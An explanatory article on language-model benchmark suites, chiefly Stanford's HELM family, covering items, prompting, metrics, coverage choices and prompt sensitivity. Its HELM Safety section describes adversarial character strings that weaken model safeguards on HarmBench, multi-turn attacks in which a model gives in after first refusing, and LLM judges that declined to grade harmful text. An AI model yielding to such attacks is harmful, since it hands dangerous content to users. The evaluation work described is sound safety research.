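# Holistic benchmark suites such as HELM as measures of the capability and safety of language models

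## What a benchmark suite is and what its scores are used to claim

A benchmark suite for language models is a planned collection of datasets, prompts and scoring rules that evaluators use to test many models under the same conditions. A language model generates text in response to a text prompt. The same model may answer medical questions, summarise news and write code, and no single test covers all of these tasks. A suite therefore combines many tests and reduces each model's results to a few scores, which readers use to decide which of two models is more capable or which is safer.

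The best-documented suite is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University launched in 2022. The launch announcement, *Language Models are Changing AI* by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, explained why published results could not be used to compare some models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test dataset in common, and the developers of several other models had published essentially no results. To allow comparison, HELM ran 30 models under the same conditions and released the prompts and answers along with the scores.

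According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since June 1, 2026, and its public rankings no longer accept new evaluations. Its item-by-item records remain available, and people who study benchmark suites in general still use them.

### One question, from dataset to table cell

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind HELM, explains its terms with an anatomy question from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of 57 multiple-choice datasets, one per subject. The question is which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer).

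A question together with its answer key is an **item**, called an "instance" in HELM. Each item in HELM consists of an input string and a list of references, which are tagged strings. The anatomy item has four references, one of them tagged "correct". Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, a guide for programmers extending HELM, also allows for items without any correct answer. A prompt that tries to elicit something harmful is a natural example, and it needs a grading rule instead of a reference answer.

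A **scenario** is a use case that the designers want to test, such as answering English questions about anatomy. In practice, it is a list of items that the designers split into training and test sets. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real use cases involve factors that such a list leaves out. For example, a student who asks a chatbot about homeostasis does not usually supply four possible answers.

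A language model continues text, and **adaptation** is the procedure that gets it to answer test questions. For a question like this one, HELM uses a prompt that contains worked questions with their answers (five by default, from the training part of the scenario), then the new question with its four lettered options, and then the word "Answer:". The same worked questions precede every test item in the scenario. The evaluators set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so that the model gives its most probable continuation. They also cap the reply at one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the options keep the order in which the dataset lists them, the right reply is the letter D. If a model starts to answer "The correct term is homeostasis", the cap stops the reply after "The".

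Evaluators could instead have adapted the model by putting each option after the question in a separate prompt and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options. This would be a different test using the same item, with no letters labeling the options.

A **metric** is the rule that turns outputs into a number. The simplest, exact match, grades an output 1 if it equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The average of these grades over all the anatomy items is the accuracy for the scenario. Liang and colleagues show a sample result sheet with an exact match of 0.571, which means the model answered about 57% of the items correctly. A scenario can have several metrics, and the same sheet also gives a score of 0.551 for robustness, which tests whether the model stays accurate despite changes such as typing errors in the questions, and 0.524 for fairness, which involves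 changes of dialect.

A model may score 0.571 whether it got the homeostasis question right or wrong, and two models with the same score may have answered quite different items correctly. The **response matrix** preserves this detail in a table with one row per model and one column per item. In the notation of *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), the entry $X_{ij}$ is 1 if model *i* answered item *j* correctly and 0 if it did not. That study compares languages using 53 such tables, one for each language on a set of mathematics problems and one for each pairing of language and subject area on a multilingual version of MMLU. In HELM's table for anatomy, the homeostasis question is one column, which records each model's single-letter answer as a 1 or a 0.

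A table of benchmark results can record more than whether each answer was right or wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines HELM's MMLU records with those of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the company Hugging Face. HELM's records are ones and zeros, while the leaderboard's are probabilities, which preserve some of the difference between a confident answer and a near miss. Of the 6,544 model entries in the combined pool, 79 have HELM records, including some for models the leaderboard lacks, such as a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the two sources also used different prompt formats, and the grades don't show which format was used, so anyone who moves grades from one table to another has to record the testing conditions separately.

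### Dataset, suite, software and leaderboard

Writers in this field use terms inconsistently. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of public bodies concerned with AI measurement, reserves "evaluation" for a set of tasks given to a model, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. "HELM" is even more ambiguous because it refers to a paper, a suite, a computer program and several public rankings.

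A dataset is a list of items, usually with answers. MMLU, which predates HELM, is a dataset covering 57 subjects, or 57 datasets if each subject is counted separately. A suite also specifies which datasets to include, how to prompt or otherwise adapt the models, and which metrics to apply. Two organisations that run MMLU with different prompts are therefore running different tests, even though the items are the same.

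Evaluation software carries out the decisions. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the front page of the program's documentation, describes an open-source Python framework with ready-made datasets, access to models from various companies, and metrics. Its parts correspond closely to the stages of the anatomy example. One component produces the items, another turns each item into a request to a model, a third sends the requests and collects the replies, and a fourth computes the statistics. NAAIMES mentions two other programs, Inspect and Moonshot, which also come with many public benchmarks installed. Such programs will run a suite whether or not it is any good, so the evaluator still has to choose the benchmarks.

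A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count it as one of the four components of a benchmark, along with a problem to solve, a standard dataset and a metric. They add that HELM, which combines several problems, datasets and metrics, raises the further question of how to aggregate the scores. A response matrix avoids this question because it keeps every grade in its own cell, but a ranking requires someone to choose a way of averaging, or some other rule, to reduce each model's grades to one position.

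HELM's volunteers still accept code for notable new models and scenarios, but its leaderboards no longer change. A model released this autumn can therefore have a HELM score, if someone runs the software on it, without appearing on a HELM leaderboard.

### Record and measurement

A score can be used to make a modest claim about how a model did on a set of questions under stated conditions. For example, someone might report that a model given particular worked examples, at temperature zero and with a limit of one token, chose the right letter on 57% of a set of anatomy questions. Anyone with the prompts and access to the model can check this claim. CRFM warns that access may lapse because companies retire old models and change the interfaces to them, and then only the saved outputs can be checked.

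The other use is as a measurement, to support the claim that one model is more capable or safer than another. The claim is about an attribute of the models, such as reasoning ability or a disposition to refuse harmful requests. Measurement theorists call such an attribute a construct. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone may conclude from the results.

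Most people who quote benchmark scores want a measure of a model's capability. In April 2026 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that its capabilities lagged behind the frontier by about eight months. CAISI ran a suite of benchmarks in five domains and fitted a statistical model to the results to place the AI models on a common scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. The headline figure expresses a gap in capabilities as a length of time, so readers who want to know how the model answered particular tasks would have to go back to the underlying grades. In its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI again reported overall capabilities and covered the model's safeguards in a separate chapter.

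Suite scores are also used to support claims about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, includes two of Stanford's suites, HELM Safety and HELM AIR-Bench, among its indicators of safety performance. A model's replies to a fixed list of prompts therefore become part of the grade for the company that built it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also lists HELM Safety among its benchmarks for security and safety.

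The smallest claim that goes beyond a model's recorded benchmark score is about how the model would perform on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be close, but their margins of error differ because only the margin for generalized accuracy has to account for how the score would change with a different selection of questions. NIST illustrated this with 22 recent models. Two models may differ significantly on the questions in the test but not across the broader universe.

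Freiesleben and Zezulka put the general point in a formula, M ∧ A → I. The measurements M do not imply the inference I by themselves; they do so only together with assumptions A. For the inference to similar items they give three assumptions that suffice:

- The test data are independent of the models, which rules out training on the test items.
- The items are independent draws from a single distribution.
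- There are enough items for the observed error rate to approximate the expected one.

Weaker versions of these assumptions are sometimes enough. Where the assumptions hold, Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the result strong enough to support claims about how models compare on the problem in question. The assumptions are harder to satisfy for a suite. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited knowledge of which models were trained on HELM's items. HELM's designers also selected its scenarios with coverage and cost in mind, rather than drawing them at random from all the things people do with language models. The phrase "other anatomy questions like these" makes reasonable sense, but it is much less clear what "other scenarios like these" would be, and so less clear what a margin of error around the pooled score refers to.

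Naming the attribute adds more to the claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that several descriptions can fit the same successes. A model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or merely good at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Both descriptions fit every scored item, but they lead us to expect different results on new cases. Similarly, a model might correctly answer D to the homeostasis question because it has a working grasp of physiology, or because it has linked a common textbook phrase to its usual term. More questions of the same sort may never tell us which. Whether a test measures the attribute it names is the problem of construct validity, which a larger sample does not by itself solve.

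Benchmark scores are even further removed from practical decisions. Reynolds follows a benchmark result through a product built on the model, the work that remains after human review, and the consequences of relying on that work. The score measures only the model's initial answers. Each later step may have its own evidence, but that evidence can't be combined if the studies concern different systems or tasks. He cites sellers of legal research tools who advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning fabricated or false statements, because of how they were built. A later preregistered test found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The sellers based their claim on the tools' design, not on a benchmark score, so the case isn't evidence against any suite, but it shows that a plausible inference can be badly wrong when nobody tests the step it depends on.

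Suites can still be useful despite these limitations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. Whether a particular comparison is justified depends on which assumptions it needs and whether they are true of the items and grades behind it.

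### Three models and eight items

In an invented example, models A, B and C answer six knowledge items, K1 to K6, and two safety items, S1 and S2. A model scores 1 on a knowledge item if it answers correctly, and 1 on a safety item if its reply satisfies the grading rule, for instance by refusing a harmful request. K4 is a word-for-word copy of K3.

| Model | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | K5 | K6 | S1 | S2 |
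|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table is a complete record of which items each model passed. But to claim from it that A is more capable than B because A answered K3 correctly and B did not, one must first decide whether A's success on K4 is new evidence or repeats the same evidence, and how to treat K1 and K6, on which all three models received the same grade. A also fails both safety items, and a single total would let its correct answers on the knowledge items offset those failures.

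## How a suite decides what to cover

In the invented example, model A would rank first on a suite that tested only knowledge and last on one that tested only safety. Designers therefore partly determine the ranking when they choose what to test.

Liang and colleagues chose HELM's coverage from the top down. They first mapped the possible uses of language models and the qualities people want from them. They then picked part of that map to test and published an account of what they had left out.

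### From a map of uses to sixteen scenarios

The map describes each scenario by its task, domain and language. The task is what the model has to do, such as answering questions or summarising. The domain is the kind of text, which the designers break down by genre, period, and the people who wrote it or whom it concerns. Their examples include answering questions in English about doctors' present-day clinical notes and detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

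"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the paper that introduced HELM, based its list of tasks on the subject areas of ACL 2022, a major conference on natural language processing, and included the usual tasks in each area. The paper acknowledges that these are not the only tasks that matter to society, or even the most important ones. The list was incomplete because companies were already offering language models for uses that researchers had not traditionally studied, and because some uses occur to people only once the technology exists.

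Testing every combination of task, domain and language would have been impractical, so the designers tried to cover a range of tasks, a range of domains and several varieties of English separately. This can miss problems that arise only in combination. For example, a suite might include toxicity detection and text by members of a marginalised group, but never test toxicity detection on that group's text.

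The designers removed tasks that did not suit English-only text models, such as translation, and then tasks that users rarely meet directly, such as picking out the names in a sentence. Dialogue went to a companion study. They kept five tasks and added a sixth group for miscellaneous classification, which gave 16 core scenarios:

- Nine test question answering. Their subjects include web searches, stories, common sense, elementary science, popular misconceptions and the academic subjects of MMLU.
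- Two test whether a model can rank passages by their relevance to a search query.
- Two test the summarising of news articles.
- The last three test the classification of film reviews as positive or negative, the detection of toxic comments, and a mixture of practical labelling jobs such as sorting questions to a bank.

If every scenario counts equally, question answering makes up nine-sixteenths of the result and film reviews one-sixteenth. These proportions don't follow from the map of uses, and they partly reflect the work involved in adding datasets. The designers included only one sentiment dataset because each addition took engineering time, and they chose film reviews because altered versions that could test robustness already existed.

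Liang and colleagues chose the metrics in a similar way. They collected 32 qualities that researchers study at AI conferences and removed those that an evaluator cannot measure just by sending a model text and reading its output. They dropped privacy and environmental impact because measuring them requires knowing how the developer built the model. They also dropped security and reliability, which depend on the wider system around the model, and trustworthiness, which depends on its social setting. Seven categories remained: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM is missing several qualities that most people would count as part of safety because outsiders could not test for them.

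The paper lists gaps in its scenarios, metrics, targeted tests, models and methods of adaptation, such as the lack of question answering in neglected English dialects and of any metric of trustworthiness. Some gaps reflect a shortage of datasets across the field. Researchers have produced hardly any in Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers, and the designers found few or none of text by elderly people. The list helps readers avoid applying a score to uses that nobody tested, though it can't correct the score itself.

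### Starting from the datasets instead

Liang and colleagues contrast their method with that of BIG-bench and the EleutherAI LM Evaluation Harness, two large collections of tests for language models. They describe each as a set of datasets, each with a standard task format and one standard metric, usually accuracy. People who build a collection from the bottom up can add any good dataset without fitting it into a scheme, but to find what is missing, they have to compare the collection with an independent list of uses.

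The HELM designers drew this contrast themselves, and it is less sharp in practice. HELM's datasets come largely from the same research literature, and half of its 42 scenarios were already in mainstream use. Drawing the map did not produce datasets where none existed. The software is also similar. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which announced a smaller successor suite, compares the HELM framework to BIG-bench and the EleutherAI harness because all three hold many scenarios, though it describes HELM as more modular. The main advantage of the top-down method is that readers can compare what the designers wanted to test with what they managed to test.

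### The scale of the 2022 evaluation

Sixteen scenarios and seven metric categories give 112 possible pairs, and Liang and colleagues measured 98 of them (87.5%). They added 26 targeted scenarios to examine particular skills and risks more closely, including reasoning, the reproduction of copyrighted text, and disinformation.

Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Ten of the models were open, 17 had limited access, for instance through a company's paid interface, and three were closed to the public. Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, including results from later papers and under any testing conditions. HELM raised this to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

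The evaluation took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. The models received about 17.4 million queries and processed about 12.2 billion tokens. The commercial APIs cost $38,001, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours. By February 2023 the number of models had grown to 34, according to *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023), a Stanford HAI brief that presented HELM to policymakers as a form of public reporting on AI models.

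The rise to 96.0% made the models easier to compare, since almost every model now had a result in almost every core scenario. But the percentage is only the share of the designers' chosen model and scenario pairs that have results, so a suite with a single scenario could reach 100%. It does not measure how much of the actual use of language models the 16 scenarios represent.

### Harm in ordinary tasks and under provocation

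Before HELM, benchmark designers usually measured accuracy on one dataset and toxicity or bias on another. A typical toxicity dataset was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for a model to continue. Liang and colleagues argued for measuring every quality on the same scenarios where possible. People care about a model's harmful output in the settings where they use it, and sharing scenarios also reveals trade-offs, such as when a model becomes more accurate but less fair.

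Their results for robustness support this. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the evaluators altered the questions, for example by adding typos, and counted its worst performance across the alterations. A reader who saw only the first figure would have no reason to expect so large a drop.

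Meta's model OPT could hardly detect toxic comments to begin with, since its original accuracy was about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Under the same kind of test, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mention White people. Its answers were therefore unstable, and more so for comments that mention Black people.

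The case for shared scenarios is weaker for bias and toxicity. The models produced little of either on the core scenarios and differed little from one another. A request to summarise a news story, for example, is unlikely to elicit abusive text. All the models produced toxic text much more readily when given the toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Evaluators therefore need prompts that are likely to elicit harmful text if they want to test how models respond to them, although the results won't show how often users send such prompts.

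Even a specialized dataset may need more than one metric. BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) contains multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, some of which do not give enough information to answer. The three most accurate models on BBQ in 2022 were also the only ones whose bias on these ambiguous questions matched common social prejudices. A table of accuracy alone would have ranked those three models highest without showing their bias.

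HELM in 2022 used both approaches, with shared metrics on the core scenarios and special datasets among the targeted ones, but its successors separated them.

### Separate boards for capability and safety

HELM Lite, released in December 2023, covered only capabilities. In its announcement, Liang and colleagues called the original suite comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". They said they had dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results had closely followed accuracy. They also dropped calibration, because many newer models' interfaces no longer revealed probabilities, and the search scenario, because it was very expensive to run.

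The first reason holds for the general trend across models, but the dropped tests could catch exceptions such as TNLG v2's sharp decline on the story questions. The second reason shows how much coverage can depend on the companies whose models are being tested, since evaluators lost a whole category of measurement when those companies stopped disclosing probabilities.

The savings let the designers add medical licensing questions, legal tasks and translation, which they had ruled out a year earlier. The other datasets were MMLU and ones covering stories, web searches, elementary science, and school and competition mathematics. The evaluators graded multiple-choice answers by exact match, and many of the short written answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. They used at most 1,000 items per scenario, and only five of the 162 legal tasks and five of MMLU's 57 subjects.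 Those five subjects did not include anatomy, so the homeostasis question does not affect a model's MMLU score on HELM Lite.

*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) introduced a separate MMLU leaderboard in May 2024 that restored the missing subjects, with a score for each of the 57. Developers had been reporting MMLU results obtained in inconsistent ways, and the new leaderboard gave every model the same simple prompts.

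*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), the first large safety leaderboard, bases its coverage on 314 risks that its developers found in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. HELM's website hosts the ranking. The developers arranged the risks in a hierarchy whose third level has 45 categories. They then checked three existing safety benchmarks against these categories and found that, for each of 21 categories, at most one of the benchmarks had any coverage.

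This method is top-down, like HELM's, and has the same weakness, because categories drawn from existing rules omit whatever the rule-makers have not thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this criticism, but approves of the link to regulation because it lets readers see whose values define harm. It also objects that the benchmark tests each model in isolation and through single exchanges. A model could pass even if it refused a dangerous request at first but gave in after several more messages.

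In November 2024 Stanford released HELM Safety, which combined five existing datasets. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wanted it to do for safety what HELM had done for capability. They cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Outside testing did not always help the public compare models either, since the UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

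The designers chose datasets to cover six kinds of risk that companies' usage policies prohibit: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They ran 24 models on these datasets.

| Dataset | What it contains | Items | Main grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes | 58,492 | Exact match |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short and plainly harmful requests | 100 | Two LLM judges |
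| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with text that helps to defeat safeguards | 321 | Two LLM judges |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts to draw harmful replies from a model | 38,961 | Two LLM judges |
| XSTest | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | 450 | Two LLM judges |

XSTest includes harmless requests so that a model can't get full marks by refusing everything. One is a question about how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a computer program. The main BBQ metric is accuracy, despite the 2022 finding that the most accurate models could also have the most worrying bias. The designers also list a bias score.

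An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. HELM Safety averages the grades of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Kaiyom and colleagues tried other judges, but some refused to read or grade harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, returned a usable grade for only 73% of one model's HarmBench replies. They therefore chose judges partly by how reliably they returned grades.

The choice of prompts can change a safety ranking. In a side comparison, Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models the HarmBench requests, then the same requests with an added string of characters, meaningless to people, that an automated method had found to weaken safeguards. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but the drop varied widely between models. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625, while GPT-4o mini fell only from 0.849 to 0.765, so which of the two ranks as safer on HarmBench depends on whether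 the suite includes this kind of attack. The evaluators don't claim that their leaderboard can certify any model as safe, and they expect even the highest-scoring models to behave unsafely at times.

### One scenario for each capability

HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025. Stanford CRFM chose one scenario for each of five capabilities, considering how recent and well made it was and whether the best models already scored near the maximum. The suite uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to measure general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to measure reasoning. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as writing a summary without commas. WildBench contains requests from conversations, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level mathematics problems.

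The grading changed along with the tasks. Only MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice, and models may reason at length before answering, so a program searches each reply for the chosen letter. Another program checks whether the IFEval answers follow the instructions. For WildBench and Omni-MATH, three LLM judges grade each answer and the evaluators average the grades. The designers also ranked models by mean score instead of the mean win rate used in the two earlier general suites.

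Each capability now depended on a single dataset, with at most 1,000 items. This design is easy to understand, but it makes the overall result sensitive to the choice of each dataset. Of the 22 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean score of 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674. Stanford CRFM attributes Gemini's position mainly to its mathematics score. Claude was best on knowledge and reasoning, and two other models led on instructions and dialogue. Because Gemini's lead was only 0.005, a different mathematics dataset might easily have put another model first.

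Adding coverage does not always change model rankings much. In September 2025, the HELM team added a leaderboard for long documents, with five tasks and 100 items from each. The models' ranking was close to their ranking on HELM Capabilities, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But the designers had picked these models for their strong results on HELM Capabilities, so the agreement might not extend to other models.

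Other leaderboards cover particular fields and languages. MedHELM applies the framework to medical tasks. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025) uses seven Arabic datasets, most of them on school subjects, grammar and other question answering. Unlike boards that separate capability from safety, it includes a safety test, AraTrust, alongside the others. Most questions are multiple-choice, and a language model grades open-ended answers based on supplied passages. Stanford produced the board with the company Arabic.AI, whose model came first, though anyone can inspect the prompts and replies. The ranking leaves out models whose step-by-step reasoning cannot be turned off.

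HELM has grown from a single suite in 2022 into a family of leaderboards. Stanford CRFM lists three flagships: HELM Capabilities, HELM Safety, and VHELM, which covers models that handle images as well as text. Because capability and safety are ranked separately, a high math score can no longer offset harmful replies. But separate leaderboards don't show how accurate and how toxic the same answer was, as the 2022 suite could.

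### A living benchmark in maintenance

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that they and others would keep extending with new scenarios, metrics and models. The successor suites partly fulfilled this plan. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue page for that dataset, records results for 81 models as of HELM Safety version 1.17.0, up from the original 24.

HELM's move to maintenance mode in June 2026 ended this growth on the leaderboards. Stanford CRFM still accepts new scenarios into the software if they are widely used, have appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, or matter to a particular community of users, so some of the gaps listed in 2022 can still be filled there. Old datasets also remain on the leaderboards. SimpleSafetyTests still supplies one of the five scores behind the HELM Safety ranking, although Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated,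 meaning that nearly all models now score near the top.

Comparisons between a new model's score and the frozen table may become less reliable as companies retire old models, including the ones HELM Safety uses as judges. If the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is retired, new models will need a different judge, and part of any difference in score may come from that change.

For models released in 2026, readers have to use other suites, such as the one CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's scale is based on different tasks from HELM's, so a model's position on it can't be read as an extension of the HELM rankings.

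## Testing every model under the same conditions

Two organisations' scores on the same dataset are comparable only if the difference comes from the models rather than from how each ran the test. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04% with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Mai and Liang point out that Google had used an elaborate prompting method in which Gemini Ultra reasoned step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a plain prompt with five worked examples. With a plain prompt of that kind, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

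To compare models fairly, an evaluator has to use the same prompts and output settings for every model, as well as the same test items and grading rule. The evaluator has little control over whether the test items were in a model's training data, or whether the name on the leaderboard still refers to the same model.

### HELM's standard conditions

Liang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts because they wanted to test the language model itself, not a system built around it for one task. They used the same five worked examples for all the items in a task, which they thought was closer to real use, where a person may have only a handful. Drawing new examples for each item, as earlier researchers had often done, makes a score depend less on which examples are picked.

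"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" ran each test three times, with different examples in the prompt. For 24 of the 28 models checked, the typical gap between the best and worst run was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied much more in some scenarios. On web-search questions with a supporting passage, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets of examples.

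For some longer answers, HELM's designers raised the temperature above zero, for example to 0.3 for one set of news summaries. They used at most 1,000 test items per scenario. They also found that identical settings can affect models unequally. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same cap on tokens may allow one model more words than another. For most tasks, HELM used a line break to end the answer, with the cap as a fallback.

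HELM Lite used one run instead of three. Liang and colleagues accepted that individual results would vary more, and hoped the results across all scenarios would remain stable.

### Three ways to ask a multiple-choice question

The format of multiple-choice questions mattered far more than the choice of examples. In the HellaSwag dataset, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a short passage. The joint format lists all four endings with letters in one prompt, as HELM did with the homeostasis question. The separate format puts each ending in its own prompt and compares the endings' probabilities. A calibrated version also corrects for how probable each ending is on its own.

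In HELM, OPT-175B answered the same HellaSwag items in three formats and scored 79.1% with the separate format, 54.8% with the calibrated one and 30.2% with the joint one. The first score made it one of the most accurate models on HellaSwag, and the last is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Not all of the difference comes from the layout, because the joint prompt contained five worked examples and the separate prompts contained none.

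This may be because OPT learned to continue text, and HellaSwag consists of text to be continued, whereas matching an ending to a letter is a different skill. All six models that Liang and colleagues compared in this way did best on HellaSwag with the separate format and worst with the joint one. If every dataset had one format that worked best for all models, evaluators could find that format and use it for all of them.

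OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, shows why they can't. The table gives the accuracy of OPT-175B and an early Anthropic model under the same three formats.

| Format | OPT-175B | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |

On a test of elementary science, OPT is slightly ahead of Anthropic's model in two formats and almost 39 points behind in the third. If each model gets its best format, Anthropic's leads by 11 points. The evaluators could have published any of the three single-format results as a comparison under the same conditions, but not the best-format result, because the two models' formats differ.

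### The same prompt or the best prompt

These results show a conflict between the ideal of giving every model the same prompt and the ideal of giving each model the prompt that suits it best.

The main argument for a common prompt is that it stops developers from choosing conditions that flatter their own models. In Mai and Liang's comparison, Anthropic had reported an MMLU score of 78.5% for Claude 2.1, and Mistral had reported 77.6% for Mixtral 8x22B. On HELM, their order reversed, with Claude at 73.5% and Mixtral at 77.8%. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested how much selective prompting could change the ranking of six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Choosing from about 40 prompts per task was enough to put any of the six in first place, even models that came last with the default prompt. The size of the effect may differ for chatbots,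 because embedding models don't write answers, but developers have the same incentive to choose favorable prompts.

Liang and colleagues also argue that, because a prompt is something a user types, a good model should respond well to ordinary wording without needing a special formula. On this view, a model that fails with a simple prompt has a real defect, and the test should count it.

The argument for separate prompts is that the same prompt can be a different test for different models. HELM gave five worked examples to T0++, which was designed to work without any, and to T5, which was not designed to learn from examples in a prompt. With one change of wording, the Anthropic model scored 67.3% on the web-search questions with passages, while BLOOM, an open multilingual model, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. The new wording probably did not remove most of BLOOM's reading ability. If a score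 is supposed to measure what a model can do, a low score caused by an unsuitable prompt is a measurement error. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers state how their models should be tested.

Giving every model identical prompts has also proved impossible. Claude 2's interface accepted only prompts laid out as a dialogue, and Claude 3 answered MMLU questions in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter. For HELM Lite's written answers, Liang and colleagues compromised: they put extra instructions around the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, but refused to tailor prompts to each model and scenario.

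Whether to use the same prompt for every model depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A common prompt is suitable for measuring how models respond to ordinary users. Measuring the most a model can do requires a search for good prompts, and the comparison is fair only if every model gets the same search.

### How much prompts matter for recent models

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) carried out such a search in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*. They tested six models on seven HELM datasets, first with a plain HELM prompt that had no worked examples and did not ask for reasoning. They then tried four other methods: the same instruction in a different software format, a request to reason step by step, and two automatic searches that used only training data to find better examples or instructions.

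Average accuracy rose by about six percentage points when each model used its best method, and the order of the models changed on five of the seven datasets. On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the plain prompt, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best methods. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so neither lead is reliable. The change on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, is less likely to be due to chance. Claude trailed o3 Mini there by 21.0% to 34.0% with the plain prompt and finished at 35.3% to o3 Mini's 34.7% with the best methods. Of the six models, only o3 Mini reasons before answering by default, so giving both models the same plain prompt meant comparing a model that reasoned with one that did not.

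Most of the improvement came from asking the models to reason, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The automatic searches added almost nothing more. Aali and colleagues also report each model's average over the seven datasets, by which the six models rank in the same order under all five methods. Averaging therefore hid the changes on single datasets, although the gap between the top two models still shrank from about six points to three.

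Changes to the question itself can also reorder models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, so the correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation was only 0.63 to 0.67 with quotation marks or line breaks around the text, but 0.87 to 0.91 with harmless-looking changes such as spaces around punctuation.

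To separate hard questions from unstable answers, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's grades into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is the grade, 1 or 0, for one version of one item. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance across items of each item's average grade over all its versions, and is large if a model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance in grades between versions of the same item, averaged over items. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up about half the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each version only once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also includes any random variation in the answers.

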